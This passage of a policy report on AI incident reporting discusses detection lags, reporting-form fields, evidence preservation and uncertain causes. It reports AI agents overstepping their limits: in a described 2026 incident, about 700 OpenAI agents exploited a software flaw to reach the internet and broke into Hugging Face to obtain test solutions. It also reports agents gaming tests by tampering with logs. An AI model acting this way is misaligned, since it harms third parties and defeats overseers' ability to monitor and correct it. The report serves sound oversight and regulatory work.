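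Statisticians can correct recent counts with a method called nowcasting. In the invented example, half of all incidents surface within six months, so doubling the 50 incidents counted for 2026 gives the correct total, 100. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applied the same idea to deepfakes and multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. McGregor, a co-author, calls nowcasting AI incidents possible but "super hard".

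The correction assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before. If better monitoring had revealed 80 of the 100 incidents in 2026 within a month, doubling that count would give 160, and the improvement would look like a surge in harm. Nowcasting also can't recover incidents that nobody ever notices. They have no lag to measure, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

The AIID's own rules create a bias in the opposite direction. Its editors usually leave out cases where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, as well as model errors that cause no harm outside a test. The database therefore omits many of the faults that developers catch within seconds. Even a complete set of detection dates for the listed incidents would cover only failures that caused harm or nearly did.

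### Incidents listed years later

Editors added some incidents to the database long after they happened. Atherton's list gives the date of each incident and the period when editors added the entries, May to July 2026, so each delay can be calculated only to within three months.

| Incident | Incident date | Gap to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Police in Maryland allegedly relied on facial recognition to arrest the wrong woman | 23 June 2021 | 4 years 10 months to 5 years 1 month |
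| An AI navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery | 19 May 2023 | 2 years 11 months to 3 years 2 months |
| Character.AI chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content | 1 June 2024 | 1 year 11 months to 2 years 2 months |

These gaps include more than the time it took to detect a problem. The arrested woman presumably knew at once that the police had the wrong person, though not necessarily that software had led them to her. The patient's stroke can't have gone unnoticed for three years, but someone had to connect it with the navigation system. After that, a journalist or court had to make the allegation public and an editor had to find it. The database doesn't show how long each step took.

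In a Taiwanese case, the delay between the news report and its listing in the AIID can be measured separately from the earlier delay. Prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance scam that began in 2022 and allegedly used AI voice-changing software. A news agency reported the indictment on 2 September 2026, three years and eight months to four years and eight months after the scam began. The AIID listed that report 73 days later, on 14 November. People who deliberately misuse AI know about the misuse from the start, so detection lag in such cases depends on when the software's provider or the victims noticed, and the entry gives no date for either.

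For some incidents, editors have to choose the starting point. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use and, because many children went into foster care, when the harm ended. An editor can treat the scandal as one incident with a very long lag, or treat each family's case as a separate incident with its own lag.

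That choice can halve the measured lag. If a system wrongly accuses ten families a month for four years before anyone notices, the lag is four years measured from the first accusation, but about two years averaged over all the families.

### How editors record what they don't know

Paeth and colleagues drew their lessons from more than 750 incidents. Besides unclear dates, they found that many incidents repeat. A translation system or chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, and a separate entry for each would overwhelm the database. The AIID therefore has a category for variants, which are new events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But news reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell whether, for example, two Tesla crashes had the same cause.

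Harm to society is even harder to record as an incident. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election fraud content to users who already doubted the result. The editors listed this as an incident even though it's unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Clearer definitions have reduced but not ended disagreement among the people who classify such entries.

The current editors' guide uses much the same test for causation as the EU's draft guidance on Article 73. Applying it always requires judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Titles use words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", and the editors don't try to settle every factual dispute. They can explain an unusual choice of date in an optional note.

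For some of the entries, researchers use a classification scheme that labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and stores the passage from the report that supports the label. As of 2024, 188 incidents had such labels. An editor can later change a potential cause to a known one, much as a company adds the root cause to its final report. An authority could use the same two labels for dates, so that readers don't mistake an estimated start of harm for an exact one.

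Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain unavailable even if reporting becomes mandatory, because the necessary logs may be missing. They point out that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

### What company records add

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research group METR, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, a kind of incident that newspapers seldom discover themselves. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

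No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is encouraging for detection if developers use such monitoring and read the results, but it partly reflects how METR found the cases. An agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a system card, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

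The collection can't fill the gap in the AIID's dates. METR scores how far each agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived, not how long it went unnoticed, and many of the public descriptions are very short. The counts also don't allow a comparison between companies. The difference between Anthropic's 21 cases and OpenAI's three may reflect what each company publishes more than how its agents behave.

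### The dates a mandatory scheme would need

A regulator could obtain the missing dates by asking for them in incident reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose standard contents for mandatory reports that would also guide voluntary reports and reports from the public. If all three types of report used the same date fields, researchers could compare incidents found by companies with those found by outsiders.

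Take an invented hiring tool that begins to reject qualified applicants after an update.

| Date to record | Example | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| First known harm | 1 March 2025 | The start of every other interval |
| First alert or complaint in the company's records | 10 January 2026 | 315 days without a signal |
| First recognition by staff that something is wrong | 1 March 2026 | 50 more days in which nobody understood the signal, for a detection lag of 365 days |
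| Initial report to the authority | 4 March 2026 | 3 days to report |
| Last known harm, or "continuing" | 5 March 2026 | 369 days of harm |
| First reading by an official | 6 March 2026 | 2 days in the authority's queue |
| AI involvement established | 20 March 2026 | 19 days from recognition to attribution |
| First public report | 1 June 2026 | 457 days from first harm to publicity |

Using only public sources, the AIID could show at most the 457 days, and it might not show even those if the newspaper didn't know when the rejections began. The full set of dates shows that the company had a complaint for 50 days without understanding it, a period that better complaint handling could shorten. It also shows a much longer period with no signal at all, which only better monitoring could shorten.

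Each date should be marked as exact, estimated or unknown. The form should let a company correct a date without erasing the old one, because investigators often find earlier cases after the first report.

DORA requires banks to report when they detected and classified an incident, while California's SB 53 requires only the date of the incident. The state's emergency office knows when each report arrives, but without the date of discovery it can't calculate the detection lag or tell from the report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline.

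## What an AI incident report can say after one, three and fifteen days

On the first day, a company knows when it detected an incident, but it may need months to find the cause. A form that accounts for this would require the dates immediately and let the company leave the cause open. Regulators can draw on three designs from 2025, though none does this perfectly.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal set out the OECD's design in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). They collected 88 possible fields from two incident databases, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a portal for product recalls, then kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The second design is the European Commission's draft template for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The third is Dixon and Frase's list of components, which Georgetown University's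 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published.

### What the three designs ask for

The last column is a rough estimate for a typical incident.

| Information | OECD | Commission | CSET | When the provider usually knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | Mandatory | Yes | If relevant | At detection |
| Date of detection | No | Yes | No | At detection |
| Other authorities informed | No | Yes | No | At detection |
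| Expected date of the next report | No | Yes | No | At detection |
| Name and version of the system | Optional | Yes | Through model and system cards | At detection, if logs identify it |
| What happened | Mandatory | Yes | Not listed separately | At detection, in outline |
| Country or place | Optional | Yes | Yes | Within days |
| Date the incident began | Optional | Yes | Yes | Within days, often revised |
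| Type of harm | Mandatory | Yes | Yes | Within days |
| Action taken | Optional | Yes | Yes | Within days |
| Safeguards already in place | No | No | Yes | Within days |
| Severity | Mandatory | Only through the type of harm | Seven factors | Within days for a death, otherwise after investigation |
| Number of people affected | Optional | Estimate | Yes | Estimate within days, reliable figure after investigation |
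| How the AI system contributed | Mandatory | "Likely causality" | All plausible factors | After investigation |
| Root cause | Optional fields on model, data and interacting systems | Final report only | Technical and other factors | After investigation |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Optional | No | No | After investigation |
| Whether the earlier risk assessment still holds | No | Yes | No | After investigation |
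| Ethical impact | Optional | No | Yes | After investigation |

Most of the remaining fields cover details of the system, such as its industry, task, degree of autonomy or licence. A provider can fill these in before an incident occurs.

The OECD's mandatory fields are poorly suited to a short deadline. A reporter may omit the date but must state how the AI system is related to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but not "unknown", so a reporter who doesn't know the cause would have to choose "other" and say so there. Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to report, including users who can't tell when a fault began or which version they used. They allow regulators to make more fields mandatory, and a regulator with a deadline should make the dates mandatory and add "not yet known" to the options on cause.

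The Commission's template works better in stages. The provider gives both the date it detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable, so an authority could see how long that judgment took. The detection field is labelled "date and time" but its format has room only for the date, which is awkward for a two-day deadline. An initial report includes preliminary findings and the investigations still planned. The provider can also in effect retract a report by filing a final report on a "non-reportable incident" and giving its reasons. When it announced the draft, the European Commission (2025) said it sought alignment with the OECD's framework, but a provider that filled in only the OECD's mandatory fields would leave out every date in the Commission's template.

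Dixon and Frase want companies to report near misses too, such as a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. They accept that some information won't be apparent at first and propose an independent agency to find it, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes. Their list of what to report would make a first report burdensome, though, since it includes seven measures of severity and an ethical assessment.

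### The evidence that points to a cause

An investigator can fill in the fields on cause only with evidence that few outsiders have. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the causes of AI agent incidents that it can reveal: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

| Evidence | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | |
| The developer's standing instructions | System |
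| Logs from the code around the model | System |
| The user's request, and outside information the agent read | Contextual |
| The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and timestamps | All three |
| **System documentation and access** | |
| Documentation, records of changes, the code itself | System |
| Exact version and settings, and access to the same model | All three, mainly by rerunning the task |
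| **Information on tools** | |
| Each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |

Suppose a shopping agent orders ten printers for a customer who wanted one. The investigator can check the request to see whether the customer typed "10" by mistake, and the shopping basket to see whether it already held nine printers. The change log might show that the developer altered the ordering code the day before. If all of these look normal, the investigator examines the agent's written reasoning and actions to see whether it misread the page or chose the wrong button.

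In this scheme, nearly all the evidence of a cognitive error is in the activity logs.

Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this evidence in the report: the exact version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the full logs, which may contain personal data, for investigators who ask. It can supply all of this without knowing the cause. According to act legal, the EU code of practice for general-purpose models places the model's outputs and the inputs behind them under root cause analysis. That analysis isn't due in the initial report, even though a developer with good logs could retrieve the inputs and outputs within days.

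According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts conducting a full investigation to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects the full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

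### Preserving evidence on day one

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. A shopping basket changes with the next click, a website's owner may edit the page that misled an agent, and a developer may replace the model version. Logs last only until their retention period ends. OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs in late May 2026. If the company had kept its logs for only 30 days, those from late May would have been gone before the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

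Emergency repairs can also destroy evidence. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI removed files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service, but it kept copies. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, those files included the credentials that revealed the link with Hugging Face. If staff had deleted the files to contain the leak without copying them, they might have taken much longer to find the link. OpenAI also reinstalled the software on compromised machines, which normally erases any data that nobody has copied.

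Agents may alter the record of an incident. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept their cheating. Developers should therefore keep copies of the logs where agents can't alter them.

An authority that receives a first notice could order the developer to preserve evidence that same day. It would need to know only which system was involved and roughly when. The order may matter more than an explanation, because a company can correct a wrong explanation on day 15 but can't restore a deleted log. US aviation rules similarly require an airline to preserve the wreckage and recordings after a crash until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Article 73 forbids some changes to an AI system before the provider has informed the authorities, but this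 may not stop routine deletion of old logs.

Logs can contain medical questions or trade secrets, so a preservation order should cover only a named system and a limited period. An order can't recover data for customers whose agreements bar the developer from storing it. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. An order should also let staff stop an ongoing attack before preserving evidence, even if they lose some of it.

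### The Hugging Face form on three dates

The form below shows what OpenAI could have reported one, three and fifteen days after its alert of 19 July. It combines fields from the three designs and adds fields for preserved evidence and the number of agents. "Unknown" means that OpenAI's published accounts don't show it had the information by that date, though its staff may have known more.

| Field | 20 July | 22 July | 3 August |
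|---|---|---|---|
| Type of report | Initial | Follow-up | Follow-up |
| Detection | 19 July, by a monitoring tool | No change | No change |
| Dates of the incident | Unknown | Unknown, but before Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July | 9–13 July |
| Systems involved | Agents in a cybersecurity test, models unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model |
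| What happened | Agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI and may have entered Hugging Face | Agents used a previously undiscovered software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | The same, with the flaw traced to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages |
| Others affected | Probably Hugging Face, others unknown | Hugging Face, others unknown | Hugging Face and four accounts on four other services, search continuing |
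| Data taken | Unknown | Test solutions, anything else unknown | Test solutions, full extent unknown |
| Number of agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Action taken | Test stopped, 22 administrator accounts created by the models removed | Flaw reported to the software's maker, controls tightened | Research model shut down |
| Evidence preserved | Files from an outside account, completeness of logs unknown | No change | Also the research model's weights |
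| Suspected cause | Unknown | Inference: the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions | The same inference, outside review under way |
| Root cause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Next report | 22 July | 3 August | Within weeks, no date set |

Moving the deadline by a few hours could change the first column, because OpenAI found the link with Hugging Face only on 20 July. If a 24-hour deadline had expired that morning, the initial report might have described a purely internal problem. It would still have been worth sending, because an official who had read Hugging Face's announcement four days earlier might have asked whether the two events were connected.

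OpenAI published most of the information in the second column in its notice of 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called those findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. It added the details in the third column on 28 and 29 July. A company can therefore give a useful account of a complicated incident two days after detecting it. However, few companies have OpenAI's resources, and OpenAI also benefited from the victim's earlier investigation.

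OpenAI gave no date for its next report, which was a weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, and that a day later OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timetable. The Commission's template would have required an expected date.

Parts of the early account changed later. The notice of 21 July mentioned a "pre-release model", which OpenAI described a week later as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later understood that misaligned behaviour had driven it. If a form had allowed only one category, fixed at the first report, the entry would have been wrong or, at best, incomplete.

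The number of agents caused the most confusion. OpenAI had named two models, and in late July the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described the attackers as two agents. But many agents can run on one model at the same time. The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In late August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported this as a correction to the earlier figure of "one or two". OpenAI's notice hadn't given the number of agents, so readers inferred it. A line reading "number of agents: unknown" might have prevented the mistake.

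### Writing down a suspicion

A company can make its uncertainty clear by labelling each statement as observed, inferred or unknown, and giving the evidence for it. For example, OpenAI observed the credentials in the agents' files and inferred that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Ezell and colleagues' category of cognitive errors needs the same care, because it describes flaws in what an agent does without assuming a human-like mind. "The agent read the email and sent the file" is an observation, while "the agent failed to recognise the email as hostile" is an inference.

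For suspected causes, the company could add rough probabilities and update them. In the earlier hospital example, company T might on day 3 give the model a 40% chance of being the main cause of the low priority, the blood pressure feed 30%, the nurse's entries 20% and anything else 10%. On day 11 the hospital discovers that the feed had sent an old reading. Suppose this discovery had a 90% chance if the feed was the main cause and a 5% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability for the feed becomes

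(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

and the probability for the model falls to about 0.07. An official who read only the first report might have warned other hospitals about the model. After the update, the official would know that the problem was probably local.

The calculation allows only one main cause, but the nurse had also left out a symptom, which may have contributed. On the form, companies could instead estimate the chance that each factor contributed, and these estimates may add up to more than 100%. Broad bands, such as "below 20%" or "above 80%", would suit most first reports better than exact figures, because the company is guessing. If the authority kept these estimates, it could eventually check whether causes that companies rated at around 70% turned out to be correct about 70% of the time.

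### When the first account is wrong

Engineers who name a cause on day one may spend the next two weeks looking for evidence that supports it, and officials may remember the first report better than the third. A form can reduce this risk by requiring at least two possible causes, or a statement of what finding would change the company's mind. Someone who did not write the first report could also review the evidence. Redwood Research began its work while OpenAI was still investigating, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. An outside team that starts this early can question an explanation before the company has committed to it.

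Companies also fear that a guess in a report will be used against them in a lawsuit. The Commission's template for high-risk systems states that filing a report is not an admission of fault, but this doesn't clearly stop a claimant from using the report as evidence. US aviation law gives stronger protection. It keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages but allows its factual reports to be used. An AI law could likewise protect the statements a company labels as inferences while letting people who were harmed use the facts.

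Confidentiality can also encourage candour. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal reporting hub, probably at the US standards agency NIST, that would allow confidential reports and give only government agencies access to sensitive specifications. That would make it safer for a company to send its best guess, but outsiders couldn't check whether the guess was honest or whether the agency acted on it. Publishing a short version with the established facts and open questions would partly address this.

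Companies should be able to correct a report without penalty, as US nuclear plants can when they retract a notice. This protection needn't cover companies that hide what they know, as Cruise did when it omitted from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If the authority keeps every dated version of a report, it can check each one against the company's logs to see what the company knew that day.

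The public may still draw the wrong conclusion from a careful report. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of a major accident, and investigators normally confine it to facts. After Air India flight 171 crashed in June 2025, the preliminary report stated that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position about a second apart. It also described a recording in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The investigators gave no cause, but many commentators blamed a pilot.

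Leaving out the cause therefore isn't enough if the facts in the report all suggest the same one. The public version of an AI incident report should list the explanations that investigators haven't ruled out, and it can omit the names of suppliers whose products are only under suspicion. OpenAI's notice of 21 July mentioned the flawed package software without naming it. The company identified it as Artifactory a week later, after telling the software's maker about the flaw.
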